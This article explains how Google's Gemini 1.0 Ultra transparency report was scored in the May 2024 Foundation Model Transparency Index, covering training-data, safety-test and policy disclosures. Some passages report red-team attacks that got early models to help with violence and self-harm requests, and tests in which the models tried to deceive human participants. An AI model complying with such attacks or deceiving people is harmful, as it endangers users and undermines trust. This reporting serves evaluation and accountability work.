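# Google's Transparency Report on Gemini 1.0 Ultra for the May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index

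## What the report is and how it was scored

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they publicly disclose about their foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. In early 2024 Google completed the index's 100-item form for the version of Gemini 1.0 Ultra that it offers to software developers. The index team scored the answers, Google approved the text, and in May 2024 the team published the completed form as Google's transparency report. Google scored 47 out of 100, third from the bottom among 14 developers.

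Each of the 100 items is an indicator, a yes-or-no question about disclosure worth one point. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) sorts the indicators into three groups. The 32 upstream indicators concern what went into building the model: the training data, the people who worked on that data, the computing hardware and the energy. The 33 model indicators concern the model itself, including its size, capabilities, risks and any mitigations (steps to make those risks less likely or less severe). The 35 downstream indicators concern release and use, from the terms of service to statistics on where in the world people use the model.

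The index awards points for disclosure, not for good conduct, so a company that fully describes a poor practice will outscore one that keeps quiet about a good one. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency and responsibility are different, but they measure transparency for practical reasons. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* lists the people who need the information: academics who rely on commercial models for research, policymakers trying to write sensible rules, and consumers who want to understand a model's limits or seek redress for harm. The team also expects published scores to lead journalists, investors and customers to put pressure on companies, and to give employees who favour openness a concrete list of things to ask for.

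### From searching to asking

For the first edition of the index, in October 2023, researchers at Stanford CRFM themselves gathered and scored the information that each of ten companies had made public by 15 September of that year. The average score was 37 out of 100.

The May 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each so that scores would be comparable, but the team asked the companies to supply the information instead of searching for it. Searching takes a lot of effort and can miss information scattered across web pages, and the passages it finds may relate only indirectly to an indicator, which leaves the scorers guessing. Asking companies also lets them disclose information they have never published. Bommasani and colleagues add in a footnote that if a systematic, high-effort search fails to find a fact, it is doubtful that the fact's being public amounts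 to transparency.

The format was modeled on the transparency reports that social media companies already issue. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) had proposed that AI developers regularly publish similar reports. Voluntary codes of conduct from the White House and the G7 also included commitments to transparency reporting, and the index team considered the 2024 forms a rudimentary version of what those codes call for.

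Between December 2023 and January 2024 the team contacted the leaders of 19 companies, and 14 agreed to take part. The other five were 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI. The team had scored Cohere and Inflection in October 2023, but both declined this time. In February 2024 each of the 14 companies named a flagship model, the only one the team would score it on, and submitted a report.

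Starting in March, two researchers separately scored every answer, a total of 1,400 decisions across the 14 developers. They agreed on 85.3% and settled the other 206 by discussion. That is about 15 disputed indicators per developer, so a gap of a point or two between companies means little.

In April the team sent the developers their scores, and the developers contested the ones they thought were wrong. They discussed the scores by email and in video meetings, where some companies clarified answers or added new information. Each company then checked its report and approved it for release. The published report is therefore a product of negotiation and differs from what Google first submitted.

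Bommasani and colleagues thank ten Google employees by name for their part in the process, more than from any other developer, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement. They also disclose that two of the seven authors had worked at Google: Percy Liang as a postdoctoral researcher in 2011 and 2012, and Shayne Longpre in 2022.

### Which Gemini

The name "Gemini 1.0 Ultra" covers two products, and the report deals with only one of them. Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 in three sizes, of which Ultra was the largest and most capable. As Google's Gemini Team (2023) explain in *Gemini*, the technical report on the models, the company first trained each model on a large body of text, code, images, audio and video. It then applied further training, called post-training, in two different ways. One produced the Gemini Apps models, which Google tuned for conversation in its own chatbot.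 The other produced the Gemini API models for developers, who build them into their own software through Google AI Studio or through Vertex AI, the AI platform of Google Cloud. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program calls on another.)

Hsiao (2024), in *Bard becomes Gemini*, announced on 8 February that Ultra 1.0 was available in Gemini Advanced, a new tier of the chatbot previously called Bard. Google Cloud had promised in December 2023 to give Ultra to selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts for early experiments. It released the model more widely to business customers on Vertex AI on 15 February 2024, and Constellation Insights' *Google Cloud rolls out Gemini models to Vertex AI customers* (2024) confirms the date. OODA Loop's *Google makes more Gemini models available to developers* (2024) reports that Google described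 Ultra as generally available "via allowlist", meaning to customers on an approved list, and notes that general availability does not usually work this way.

Google chose the API version as its flagship. The API and app versions share their initial training, so much of the information about data and hardware would be the same for both, but they differ after that. In the app, Google adds a system that connects the model to tools such as Google Maps and Google Flights and that filters and ranks its responses. On Vertex AI, the customer gets safety filters with default thresholds set by Google Cloud, guidance in the product documentation, and a feedback channel inside the Vertex interface. The downstream part of the form covers the Vertex AI version, which is a different product from the Gemini chatbot.

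Google submitted its form in the same month that Ultra reached Vertex AI, so the product had been on general release for two weeks at most and there was little history of use to report. Ultra was also about to lose its position as Google's top model. On the day of the Vertex AI release, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it said performed at Ultra's level.

The index team had advised developers to choose their flagship by resources spent, capability and impact on society. It could not check the choice from outside, and Bommasani and colleagues concede that a company could pick the model it had documented best.

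### How to read an entry

The report consists of 100 entries with the same layout. To earn the point for the entry on wages, for example, a developer has to disclose what it pays for data labor, the work of people who write, label or rate the data used in training. Human experts wrote some of the example answers for Gemini's post-training, and human raters compared the model's candidate responses so that it could learn which ones people prefer.

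An entry opens with the developer's answer, called the disclosure. Google's was that its vendors must pay these workers at least a local living wage. A note then gives the index's guidance on what counts for the indicator. The next fields list references, which are the documents that support the answer, and give a justification for the score. In this case the supporting text is in the technical report, where the Gemini Team say that vendors are contractually required to pay the living wage. The final field, headed "new disclosure?", records whether the information was still unpublished when the 2024 scoring process began.

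Google's answer on wages earned no point because it promised a living wage without giving a figure. That promise sets a floor, but a living wage in one country may be several times that in another, so readers still don't know what anyone earns. Bommasani and colleagues mention several companies that gave assurances that their pay exceeded the local minimum wage, and those didn't meet the standard either. Among the developers that acknowledged using outside data workers, only Stability AI disclosed the wages. The team still thought statements like Google's were worth making public, and the report includes them with a score of zero. A rejected answer is an entry like this one, where the scorers found the answer or reference insufficient.

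The justification field is probably the index team's explanation of the score, not Google's defence of its own answer. Stanford CRFM wrote that, for the October 2023 edition, its researchers finalized the scores "along with justifications and sources" after hearing from the companies. On the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues write that the reports make explicit where "we felt the disclosure was insufficient to award a point." Neither passage explicitly identifies who wrote the field, so this is an inference. Whoever wrote it, Google approved the whole document and would have seen the wording before publication.

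### The scoring rules

Four rules affect how much the final number can bear.

Answers must be explicit. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the indicator on who owns the hardware used to build the model. A company gets no credit unless it names the owner, even if it thinks the owner is too obvious to mention. The aim is that anyone could re-score the form and reach the same result without guessing what a company meant.

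An indicator scores zero if the developer gives neither an answer nor a reference, and the team does not search for the missing information. This is the largest change from October 2023, when the researchers sometimes found passages in a company's documentation that satisfied an indicator the company thought it had not met. The 2024 method rests on the assumption that companies know their own documents best. Google can therefore publish a fact on its website and still earn no point for it if it leaves the indicator blank.

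A developer can score on some indicators by stating that it does not do or have something. OpenAI's only change from the first edition was to explain that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-generated text because the tool was inaccurate, and that it therefore could not detect GPT-4's output. This raised its score by one point. Such statements had a much larger effect on data labor scores. Three developers reported that they used no data workers from outside their own organization, and the average score on that topic across all 14 developers was 50%. Without those three, it would have been 36%. Several companies that release their models openly lost points on mitigations because they did not state that they had applied none.

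The team describes its scoring as generous. It could not award half-points, and says it mostly rounded up when an answer seemed to deserve one. It also did not allow "not applicable" as a score, although several companies asked for it, arguing that certain indicators did not suit their business.

Rounding up inflates a score, while the treatment of blanks can make it lower than the public record warrants. Google's 47 is best read as a measure of what Google was willing and able to put on this form in the spring of 2024, and only loosely of everything it had published about Gemini.

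### Forty-seven points

Google earned 6 of the 32 upstream points (19%), 18 of the 33 model points (55%) and 23 of the 35 downstream points (66%). Nearly half of the points it missed, 26 of 53, were upstream points, which concern how Google built the model.

Of the 53 entries on which Google missed a point, it left 38 blank and the scorers rejected its answers on the other 15, so strict marking explains fewer than a third of the missing points. These figures come from an entry-by-entry count of the published report and are not a finding of the index itself.

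The reason a company leaves an entry blank is harder to determine. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they had the information but would not release it, for instance because of legal exposure over training data or to protect trade secrets. Others did not have it and would have found it costly to produce, or depended on an outside party, such as a computing provider, to supply it. Large companies might also have to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing a single answer. The team did not link these explanations to particular companies, so any of them could explain Google's 38 blanks.

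## What Google disclosed about training the model, and about its sale and use

Google did worst on the upstream indicators and best on the downstream ones. A count of the published entries by topic gives these scores:

| Upstream topic | Points | Downstream topic | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0 of 10 | Usage policy | 5 of 5 |
| Data labor | 2 of 7 | User data protection | 3 of 3 |
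| Outside access to the data | 0 of 2 | Distribution | 4 of 7 |
| Computing | 1 of 7 | Feedback | 2 of 3 |
| Methods | 3 of 4 | Impact | 2 of 7 |
| Privacy and copyright mitigations | 0 of 2 | Model behavior policy | 1 of 3 |
| | | User interface, model updates and documentation | 6 of 7 |

Many downstream questions are about rules, such as who may use the model, for what purposes, and what Google may do with customers' data. A company that sells software to businesses needs most of these rules for its contracts anyway. Bommasani and colleagues call disclosing such policies "a relatively light lift", but add that it still has a drawback, because a list of forbidden uses also points to ways the model might fail. The upstream questions are about what went into one particular model, and the answers could help a competitor or someone suing over copyright.

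### The six upstream points

Three of the six points were for methods. This category covers the stages of training, the objective at each stage, the main software, and anything else the developer depended on. *Gemini*, the technical report, describes the stages, objectives and software in some detail, so these most likely earned the three points. After training Gemini on example answers, Google built a separate reward model from the raters' comparisons and used its ratings to adjust Gemini further. The main software was JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, and Pathways, which lets a single program coordinate an entire training run.

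Google earned two of the seven points for data labor, probably because the Gemini Team confirm in the technical report that Google used people to create and rate data, and describe protections for those workers. They write that data collection follows Google DeepMind's own standards, which draw on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition. They also limit how long raters of harmful images spend on that material each day. They don't name the vendors that supply the workers, and the promise of a living wage did not earn the point for wages.

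The sixth point was for disclosing who owns the computing hardware. Google named two generations of its tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips it designs for machine learning, TPUv4 and TPUv5e. A chip's name does not fully establish who owns it, since Google also rents TPUs to cloud customers, and the index requires an explicit statement. The technical report says Google trained Ultra on "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators owned by Google". The chip names were not enough for the separate hardware indicator, which requires the number of chips used as well as their type.

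Google could have been more exact even about the type of chip. Its answer lists both chips, as does the model card, a summary sheet at the back of the technical report. In the main text, the Gemini Team mention only TPUv4 for Ultra and say that the choice of chip depended on the model's size.

The main text also allows a rough estimate of the missing number of chips. Google arranges TPUv4 chips in groups of 4,096, called SuperPods, and it combined SuperPods in several data centers to train Ultra. It therefore used at least two SuperPods, or about 8,000 chips less a few held back as spares, but it could have used many more.

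### What Google had published but did not claim

Google left blank the form's questions about filtering and curating its training data, although the technical report, which it cites most often elsewhere on the form, discusses both.

The Gemini Team write that they filtered all their datasets for quality, using both hand-written rules and models trained to classify text. They removed test questions from the training data so that the model could not score well by having seen the answers. They chose the final mix of data by experiment, and gave more weight to specialized material towards the end of training. This account of curation describes a procedure but gives no thresholds or proportions. The scorers usually awarded the point in borderline cases, so the account had a reasonable chance of earning it.

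The case that Google disclosed how it filtered harmful content is weaker, because the index requires a description of the filter and the Gemini Team write only that they removed harmful content in line with Google's policies. Elsewhere they list the main subjects of their safety policies, including child sexual abuse, hate speech, harassment and instructions for making weapons. A reader can guess from this list what the filter was meant to catch, but not how it worked or how much it removed.

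Google also earned no point for data augmentation, which means adding to the collected data, for instance with machine-made examples. The technical report does, however, describe its methods in some detail. Google generated synthetic examples to teach the model to follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. To extend the model to other languages, it machine-translated English prompts and answers. At least three people rated each translated pair, and Google kept the pair only if most of them judged the translation accurate. For safety training, it had a language model revise answers to fit extracts from Google's content policy.

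Google may have thought these passages too vague to submit, or it may have preferred not to draw attention to its training data. It could also have misunderstood the questions, which Bommasani and colleagues suspect happened often across the 14 developers. Full credit for curation, filtering and augmentation would have raised Google's upstream score only from 6 to 9 out of 32 and its total from 47 to 50.

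### What Google kept to itself

For most of the other missing upstream points, Google had published nothing that would have earned them.

The Gemini Team list web documents, books, code, images, audio and video as the sources of the initial training data. They don't name any website, publisher or collection, so an author can't tell from the list whether Google used their book. For the later training, they mention prompts from unnamed vendors and unnamed "third-party licensed sources". Their account of filtering covers quality and harmful content but does not mention removing personal information or copyrighted work, the subjects of the two indicators on privacy and copyright mitigations.

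Bommasani and colleagues note that developers take a legal risk in revealing training data that includes copyrighted, private or illegal material. Only one of the 14 developers, the group behind the open code model StarCoder, earned points on who created the data, its copyright status, its licenses and the personal information it contains. Google's zeros in these four areas therefore do little to distinguish it from the other developers.

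Google appears to have given outsiders no way to search or obtain the initial training data, even testers it had chosen itself. It gave a small number of independent groups several weeks with a version of Ultra to test its safety, but the technical report states that they had no "queryable or direct external access" to that data. The index covers both forms of access.

The amount of data and the amount of computing are also missing, and here a single number would have revealed a good deal. For its largest models, Google chose the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) using a method from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. The method finds the best balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data for a fixed computing budget. A common rule of thumb from that work is about 20 tokens for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A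 standard approximation for the computing is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model with *N* parameters, this gives:

- training data ≈ 20*N* tokens
- computing ≈ 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² operations

A model with one trillion parameters, for example, would need about 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A model half that size would need half the data and a quarter of the computing. The rule comes from models trained on text, so it would be only a rough guide to one trained on images and sound as well. Still, anyone who knew one of the three quantities could have estimated the other two, but Google disclosed none of them. The model card in the technical report lists both the model's statistics and its computing requirements as "Not reported."

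Google did not publish Ultra's training time either. The Gemini Team write that the initial training of Gemini Pro, the next size down, took "a matter of weeks" and a fraction of Ultra's resources. They are more precise about efficiency, reporting that the share of time spent on useful work in the largest training job rose from 85% to 97%. This figure is valuable to engineers, but readers can't use it to calculate energy use or emissions without the number of chips and the length of the run.

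Other companies could answer these questions. Writer, a startup that sells language models to businesses, told Bommasani and colleagues that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and causing 207 tonnes of carbon emissions. Google owned its chips and did not have to ask a cloud provider, so it almost certainly knew how many it had used and for how long, and it could at least have estimated the energy. Competition is a better explanation for these zeros than ignorance, since rivals could use the scale of a training run to work out what it would take to match the model.

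### Rules written for many products

Google earned all eight points for usage policy and user data protection. The usage policy questions cover who may use the model and for what, how the developer enforces those limits, whether it explains its enforcement decisions, and whether users can appeal. The user data questions cover how the developer protects the data, what it may do with it, and how outsiders might access it.

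For these answers Google relied heavily on policies that cover Google Cloud or its generative AI products in general. The technical report shows how few of the rules are specific to Gemini. It lists six documents that govern the models' release:

- the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy
- the Google terms of service
- the Generative AI terms of service
- the Google Cloud Platform terms of service
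- the Gemini Privacy Notice
- the Google Cloud Privacy Notice

Five of the six are general. The only one with Gemini in its title appears to cover the chatbot but not the version for developers.

General policies are good answers to these questions. They are public and form part of a contract, and a customer who wants to know whether Google may train on its data needs the contract more than a research paper. But the policies would apply in much the same way to another model on Google's cloud platform, so the eight points are evidence that Google Cloud has a full set of customer policies but contain very little information about Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

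Google's score was much lower on model behavior policy, where it earned one point of three. A model behavior policy restricts what the model produces, while a usage policy restricts what customers do. The index covers what the restrictions are, how the developer enforces them, and how the two policies work together. General contract terms are less useful here. The technical report lists kinds of content that Google doesn't want its models to generate, and describes safety training and default filters that limit such content. It does not explain how a violation of the model behavior policy relates to a violation of the usage policy, for instance when a customer deliberately prompts the model to produce forbidden content.

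Google had product-specific material on some of the remaining downstream topics, such as the feedback channel in Vertex AI and the guidance for developers.

### Three new disclosures

Google's report contains only three new disclosures, all of them downstream. In each, Google says that something does not exist, has not happened or is someone else's responsibility.

Google says no Google products depend on the Gemini 1.0 Ultra API model. This seems to conflict with a note in the same report, where the scorers treat the Gemini app as a distribution channel for the model. Both can be right only if "the model" means different things in the two places.

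If "the model" means the API version alone, Google's answer is right, at least for the chatbot. The Gemini Team explain that the app runs on a version with different post-training, so the app isn't a channel for the API version. If "the model" means Ultra in general, the scorers are right about the app and Google's answer is wrong, because Google sold access to Ultra through Gemini Advanced. The model card also describes Gemini as a building block for features in Google products, and names the Gemini app and Search Generative Experience, which adds AI-written answers to Google Search.

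It is fairer to read the answer narrowly, since Google had chosen the API version as its flagship and was answering about that. Still, the answer could easily mislead someone who read only the form into thinking that Google did not use its most capable model in its own products, when a closely related version was the main attraction of its paid chatbot.

Google also disclosed that it had not yet taken any enforcement action under its prohibited use policy. This could mean that customers behaved well, that Google did not detect violations, or that it detected some and chose not to act. The first is quite plausible, since Google had only just released the product. The statement presumably refers to this model alone, although the policy is general and Google's chatbot had by then been open to the public for almost a year.

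A zero reported at launch is of little use without later figures. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that AI developers publish reports like those from social media platforms, which detail policy violations and government requests for user data. One of their examples is YouTube, which Google owns, so Google already has experience publishing this kind of information.

In its last new disclosure, Google said that its business customers are responsible for giving their own users redress, meaning a remedy for harm the model causes. If a bank builds a chatbot on Ultra and the chatbot gives a customer damaging advice, that person has to seek redress from the bank.

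This answer earned a point even though it offers no remedy from Google. The index gives the point for disclosing a mechanism for redress or for stating that there is none, and Google's answer is close to such a statement. A harmed user at least learns where to complain, but not whether the bank has a complaints procedure or whether Google would help establish what went wrong.

### Who uses the model

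Google scored two points for impact, one of them for redress. The other must have been for disclosing a way of monitoring use, because Google left the question on downstream applications blank and no developer scored on the remaining four indicators. Those cover affected market sectors, the number of people affected, usage reports and geographic statistics. Google also left the questions on users, sectors and geography blank, so the public could not learn from the form what customers had built with Ultra, how many people those products reached, or in which industries and countries.

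Bommasani and colleagues partly excuse developers in general, because a company that supplies a model often doesn't know how people use it unless the business that deploys it passes the information on. This excuse only partly applies to Google. Google could not necessarily see who was using a customer's chatbot, or for what. But it ran Vertex AI, billed the customers and had approved them individually for access to Ultra, so it could have counted these customers and grouped them by country and industry without identifying anyone.

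Google could have written on the form that the product was very new, which is the better excuse for the gap, or given the number of approved customers at launch, but it did neither. OpenAI and Meta also scored nothing on the same four questions, although their models had been available for much longer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still lists use and impact after release among the subjects on which companies are most opaque, along with training data and the computing used for training.

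## What Google disclosed about the model and its safety tests

In a count of the published entries, Google's 18 points out of 33 on the model indicators break down by topic as follows:

| Topic | Points |
|---|---|
| Model basics | 5 of 6 |
| Access for outsiders | 2 of 3 |
| Capabilities | 4 of 5 |
| Limitations | 1 of 3 |
| Risks | 3 of 7 |
| Mitigations | 2 of 5 |
| Trustworthiness | 1 of 2 |
| Inference | 0 of 2 |

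Google earned 11 of 14 points for basics, access and capabilities, but only 7 of 17 for the safety-related topics of limitations, risks, mitigations and trustworthiness.

### The model and its abilities

The one point Google didn't get for the basics was almost certainly the one for model size. *Gemini*, the technical report, gives the parameter counts of the two small Nano models, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion, but not of Ultra.

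Google's answer on architecture wrongly describes Ultra as a Transformer encoder. The Transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, and it comes in two main forms. An encoder reads a whole passage and turns it into an internal representation, which is useful for sorting or searching text. A decoder, which a chatbot or writing tool needs, writes text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. The Gemini Team write that the models build on "Transformer decoders", and their model card for Ultra describes it as "decoder-only". Specialists would spot the error, but a policymaker relying on the form would not. Google approved the text with the error, and the scorers seem to have awarded the point anyway.

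Google's access score reflects how it sells the model. Customers can send the model questions and read its answers, but Google missed the third point because they can't download it.

Google's account of the model's capabilities is much better. The best-known result is a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects on which human experts score about 89.8%. The Gemini Team explain that the model worked through each question 32 times and gave the majority answer if enough attempts agreed. Otherwise, it gave its most likely answer without written reasoning. Ultra scored 83.7% with a simpler method, in which it saw five sample questions with answers and then responded once. That is below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Because Google published both results, readers can see that Ultra's lead depended on the method.

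The only capability point Google missed was for evaluation by outsiders, because it did not identify any specific outside test of what Ultra could do. Outsiders may well have run such tests by the spring of 2024, but developers get credit in the index only for what they state.

Google also scored no points on the two indicators for inference (running the finished model), which cover the time and computing the model needs for a set task. The Gemini Team calls Ultra "efficiently serveable at scale" on Google's chips but publishes no figures for time or computing.

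### Bias and toxicity

The seven risk points are for describing the risks, illustrating them, testing for unintentional harm, testing for intentional harm, making each kind of test repeatable, and having outsiders evaluate the risks. Unintentional harm includes biased or abusive text that appears in ordinary use. Intentional harm comes from people deliberately misusing the model, such as to deceive others or break into computers.

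For unintentional harm Google cited two tests, and the scorers judged the results of both too imprecise.

One test was the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). Its designers wrote questions based on harmful stereotypes, and a model's answers can reinforce or challenge them. For example, a model might read a passage about an old man and a young man and be asked which of them struggled with his phone, when the passage gives no evidence either way. The bias score runs from −1, for answers that always go against the stereotype, to 1, for answers that always follow it. The Gemini Team report that the average score "stays close to zero".

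Google didn't give the average as a number, and even an exact average could hide bias against particular groups. A model that scored 0.3 on stereotypes about age and −0.3 on stereotypes about religion would average zero while treating both groups badly. Google published no breakdown by group. It also ran two older tests of gender bias, Winogender and Winobias, but didn't give separate scores for them. The Gemini Team acknowledge that highly capable models soon reach close to 99% accuracy on most of these datasets, and conclude that the field needs new measures that go beyond binary gender and common stereotypes.

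The toxicity test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for a model to complete. Google had the model continue 10,000 non-toxic openings and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic classifier of abusive language. The Gemini Team write that the average toxicity score "fluctuates at around 6%" during training. This could mean that almost all the continuations had low toxicity scores, or that most were harmless and a few were highly toxic.

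Google took these measurements during the initial training, before the safety training that shaped the version it sells, so customers would have learned little about the product on Vertex AI even from a precise figure. Still, the toxicity result includes a figure, and the scorers usually rounded up, so Google might have considered its score unfair.

Google described more relevant results without giving figures. The Gemini Team tested the finished API models, with the safety filters off, on hostile prompts in 12 languages. They report that the rate of policy violations fell over time, and that medical advice and harassment still particularly needed improvement. In early tests with hostile images, the models sometimes wrote captions that broke Google's policies, and later versions did notably better. Google must have measured the violation rates to know that they fell. Publishing them would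 have given customers a much clearer picture of the models' safety than BBQ or RealToxicityPrompts could.

### Factuality

Google's test of factual accuracy shows that the company could report precise safety results when it chose to. Google probably received for this test its only point in trustworthiness, which covers how reliable a model's answers are.

The Gemini Team measured three things. Human raters checked the facts in answers to questions that came with no source. They also checked whether the model stuck to a source when it had one. An automatic test then measured how often the model admitted that it couldn't answer an unanswerable question, such as one based on a false premise. The team compared a version with no training aimed at factuality with the final version:

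| Measure | Without factuality training | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with factual errors | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Faithfulness to a given source | 40.2% | 60.0% |
| Unanswerable questions handled correctly | 0% | 69.3% |

Google gives 95% confidence intervals for the measures of errors and faithfulness. The intervals for the two versions don't overlap, so the improvements are unlikely to be due to chance. Google says the error rate halved, which slightly overstates the fall from 6.7% to 3.8%.

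All these numbers are for Gemini Pro. Google published no such comparison for Ultra, the model the transparency report covers, though a larger model with similar training would probably do at least as well. If this result earned the point, the scorers were lenient. They withheld the other trustworthiness point, which is for tests that outsiders could repeat, and the technical report does not identify the questions Google used.

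### Persuasion and cybersecurity

Google earned the point for testing intentional harm with two of its evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable large-scale harm. One evaluation covered persuasion and deception, and the other covered offensive cybersecurity.

Google tested persuasion by having Pro and Ultra try to persuade or deceive human participants in one-to-one conversations. The Gemini Team write that the models succeeded in some cases but "the overall results were mixed". They don't give the number of participants, what the models tried to make them do or believe, or the success rate.

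To test cybersecurity skills, Google gave the models capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The models could type commands into a Bash shell, a standard text interface for controlling a computer. Ultra solved various entry-level challenges, but every model struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. Google also tested whether the models could recognize security fixes and find weaknesses in source code, and their accuracy on both was "notably low". The technical report does not give the number of challenges Google set or the number Ultra solved.

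"Mixed" and "notably low" are no more precise than "close to zero", which earned no point for bias. Google probably earned this point because it cited a second source. The Gemini Team had promised more detail on the dangerous-capability tests in an upcoming paper, and the form cites a paper on those tests that Google DeepMind researchers published in March 2024.

The indicator requires results by the time of the model's release, but the March paper came out about a month after Google released Ultra on Vertex AI. The paper also came out after Google had submitted its form, so Google presumably added the citation during the later discussions with the scorers.

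The summary in the technical report may have been published in time. The version that contains it describes the chatbot as "formerly known as Bard", so Google can't have finished it much before the renaming on 8 February. The Gemini Team also write that the API version of Ultra "will be available" on Vertex AI, which suggests they drafted that passage before Ultra was released there. On a strict reading, Google had at best published a vague result on time and a detailed one a month late. The scorers accepted the combination. A month's delay matters little to a researcher, but a business deciding in February whether to build on Ultra would not have had the details.

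Google ran three other dangerous-capability tests, and the Gemini Team describe the design of one, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in more detail. They asked the models 50 hostile questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks, and experts judged how accurate the answers were and how useful they would be to a non-expert. For chemical hazards, they used more than 360 questions with fixed answers. They conclude that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm, but again publish no scores.

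### Tests by outsiders

The independent groups that tested Ultra for Google could have made up for some of this vagueness. The Gemini Team write that they chose the groups for their expertise in subjects such as cybersecurity, weapons risks, bias, and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help). Each group designed its own methods and prompts and wrote its report independently of Google. Google gave them access to a December 2023 version of Ultra through Vertex AI or a chat window.

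These are good conditions for an independent evaluation, but the groups could not examine the model's inner workings or test it as it was before safety training. Those using the programming interface could turn down or switch off some safety filters, but Google wanted most testing done with the filters on, because ordinary users would have them too.

Google earned no point for outside evaluation of risks because detailed results were not public. The outside groups reported to Google's developers and its internal governance bodies. The technical report does not name the groups or describe anything they found, so readers have to trust that the tests happened, the testers were competent and independent, and nothing alarming turned up. Google may have good reasons to withhold parts of a report on weapons risks, but those reasons hardly apply to bias or factual accuracy.

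Google was more open about some of its internal testing. The Gemini Team report that staff and outside experts, acting as attackers, used simple tricks to get early versions of the model to comply with requests that promoted violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. The team say they used this finding to fix the problem in later models. In a separate exercise on the API version of Ultra, attacks succeeded across the areas of Google's content policy, and more often when the testers tried harder. Even without success rates, a developer can learn from these results that the safety training reduces harmful output but does not reliably stop a determined user.

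### Limitations

Google answered the form's question about limitations with examples of the model's weak cybersecurity skills. The scorers did not accept these as a description of limitations.

Their decision was reasonable. To earn the point, a developer must give a reasonably full account of what the model can't do, so that people know when not to rely on it. Poor performance at hacking is technically a limitation, but few customers would buy Ultra for that purpose. For most of them it suggests lower risk, and it would not help a hospital or law firm decide whether to trust the model's answers.

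Google's form left out a better passage. In their conclusion, the Gemini Team write that large language models make up information and struggle with cause and effect, logical deduction and reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances. The passage might not have satisfied the scorers, because it is about language models in general.

The technical report also describes weaknesses specific to Gemini. On difficult prompts containing several instructions, the chatbot version of Ultra followed 87.4% of the individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 54.1% of the prompts, which matters to a business that wants to automate a task with many conditions. The Gemini Team also found that the models worked less well on photographs from poorer regions and from places outside North America and Europe, and the team had not yet tested Ultra on audio. Google could have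 given an adequate answer by briefly listing these findings.

Readers would not have learned much about the model's limitations from the model card. Its "Known Limitations" entry refers them to the impact assessment section, which mostly covers how Google identifies risks such as hateful content and surveillance.

Google scored one point on the three indicators for limitations, most likely on the indicator that covers whether outsiders can evaluate the model's limitations. Any customer with API access can do that, so the point is very little evidence of what Google itself had told them.

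### Describing, demonstrating and measuring mitigations

The index gives a developer one point for describing its mitigations, one for showing examples of the model's behavior with and without them, and one for measuring how much difference they made. Google earned only the point for description.

Google describes its safety training fairly thoroughly. The Gemini Team listed about 20 types of harm and collected requests likely to provoke each one. Policy experts and engineers wrote some requests based on failures they had seen, and others came from language models and automated attacks on the model. Google then based its safety post-training on these requests. The team found that text-only safety examples did little to help the model safely handle harmful requests that combined text with images, so it made a separate set of examples for those.

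The technical report also gives an example in which a user asks for help with a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard, built on Google's previous model PaLM 2, writes the page and praises its persuasiveness. A newer chatbot built on Gemini Pro objects that the claim is false and suggests adding clear disclaimers if the page is satire. The Gemini Team present this as evidence that their mitigations improve safety. But the two chatbots run on different models, which could explain part of the improvement, and neither runs on Ultra.

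To measure how well a mitigation works, Google would have to give Ultra the same harmful requests with and without the mitigation and report how often each version gave a harmful answer. The Gemini Team write that they compare mitigated models with unmitigated ones, but they give no results for harmful content. The factuality test uses this design, comparing versions of one model with and without the relevant training, but it measures factual errors and covers only Pro.

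The lack of a measurement is a serious gap because a long description can give a false impression of safety. Two companies could follow the same procedure, and one might cut harmful answers by 90% and the other by 20%, depending on the quality of their examples and the time they spent. A model can also become safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The Gemini Team acknowledge this trade-off, noting that a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. Without figures for both harmful answers and needless refusals, a customer can't tell how Google balanced safety against helpfulness.

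Google got its other mitigation point because outsiders could test its safety filters. Someone who can adjust the filters can send the same request at different settings and compare the answers. This doesn't work for post-training, which the Gemini Team write is mostly how they reduce safety risks in the model. Customers can't switch post-training off, and even the independent testers did not have the model from before it. The point therefore doesn't cover the larger part of Google's protections, which nobody outside the company could measure.

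### The decision to release

The index's downstream indicators also cover how a developer decides whether to release a model. Google earned no point for this, so its account of safety is incomplete, because test results protect the public only if a bad result can delay or stop a launch.

The Gemini Team say that a group at Google DeepMind assesses a model's likely benefits and harms, and that an internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the assessment. At important milestones, staff from outside the development team run separate tests using questions the developers haven't seen. They share only general findings with the developers, so that the developers can't train the model to pass these tests. Google measures "launch readiness" against its safety policies. The product review for the API version of Ultra led to extra safety tests on business data and to the default filters on Vertex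 AI.

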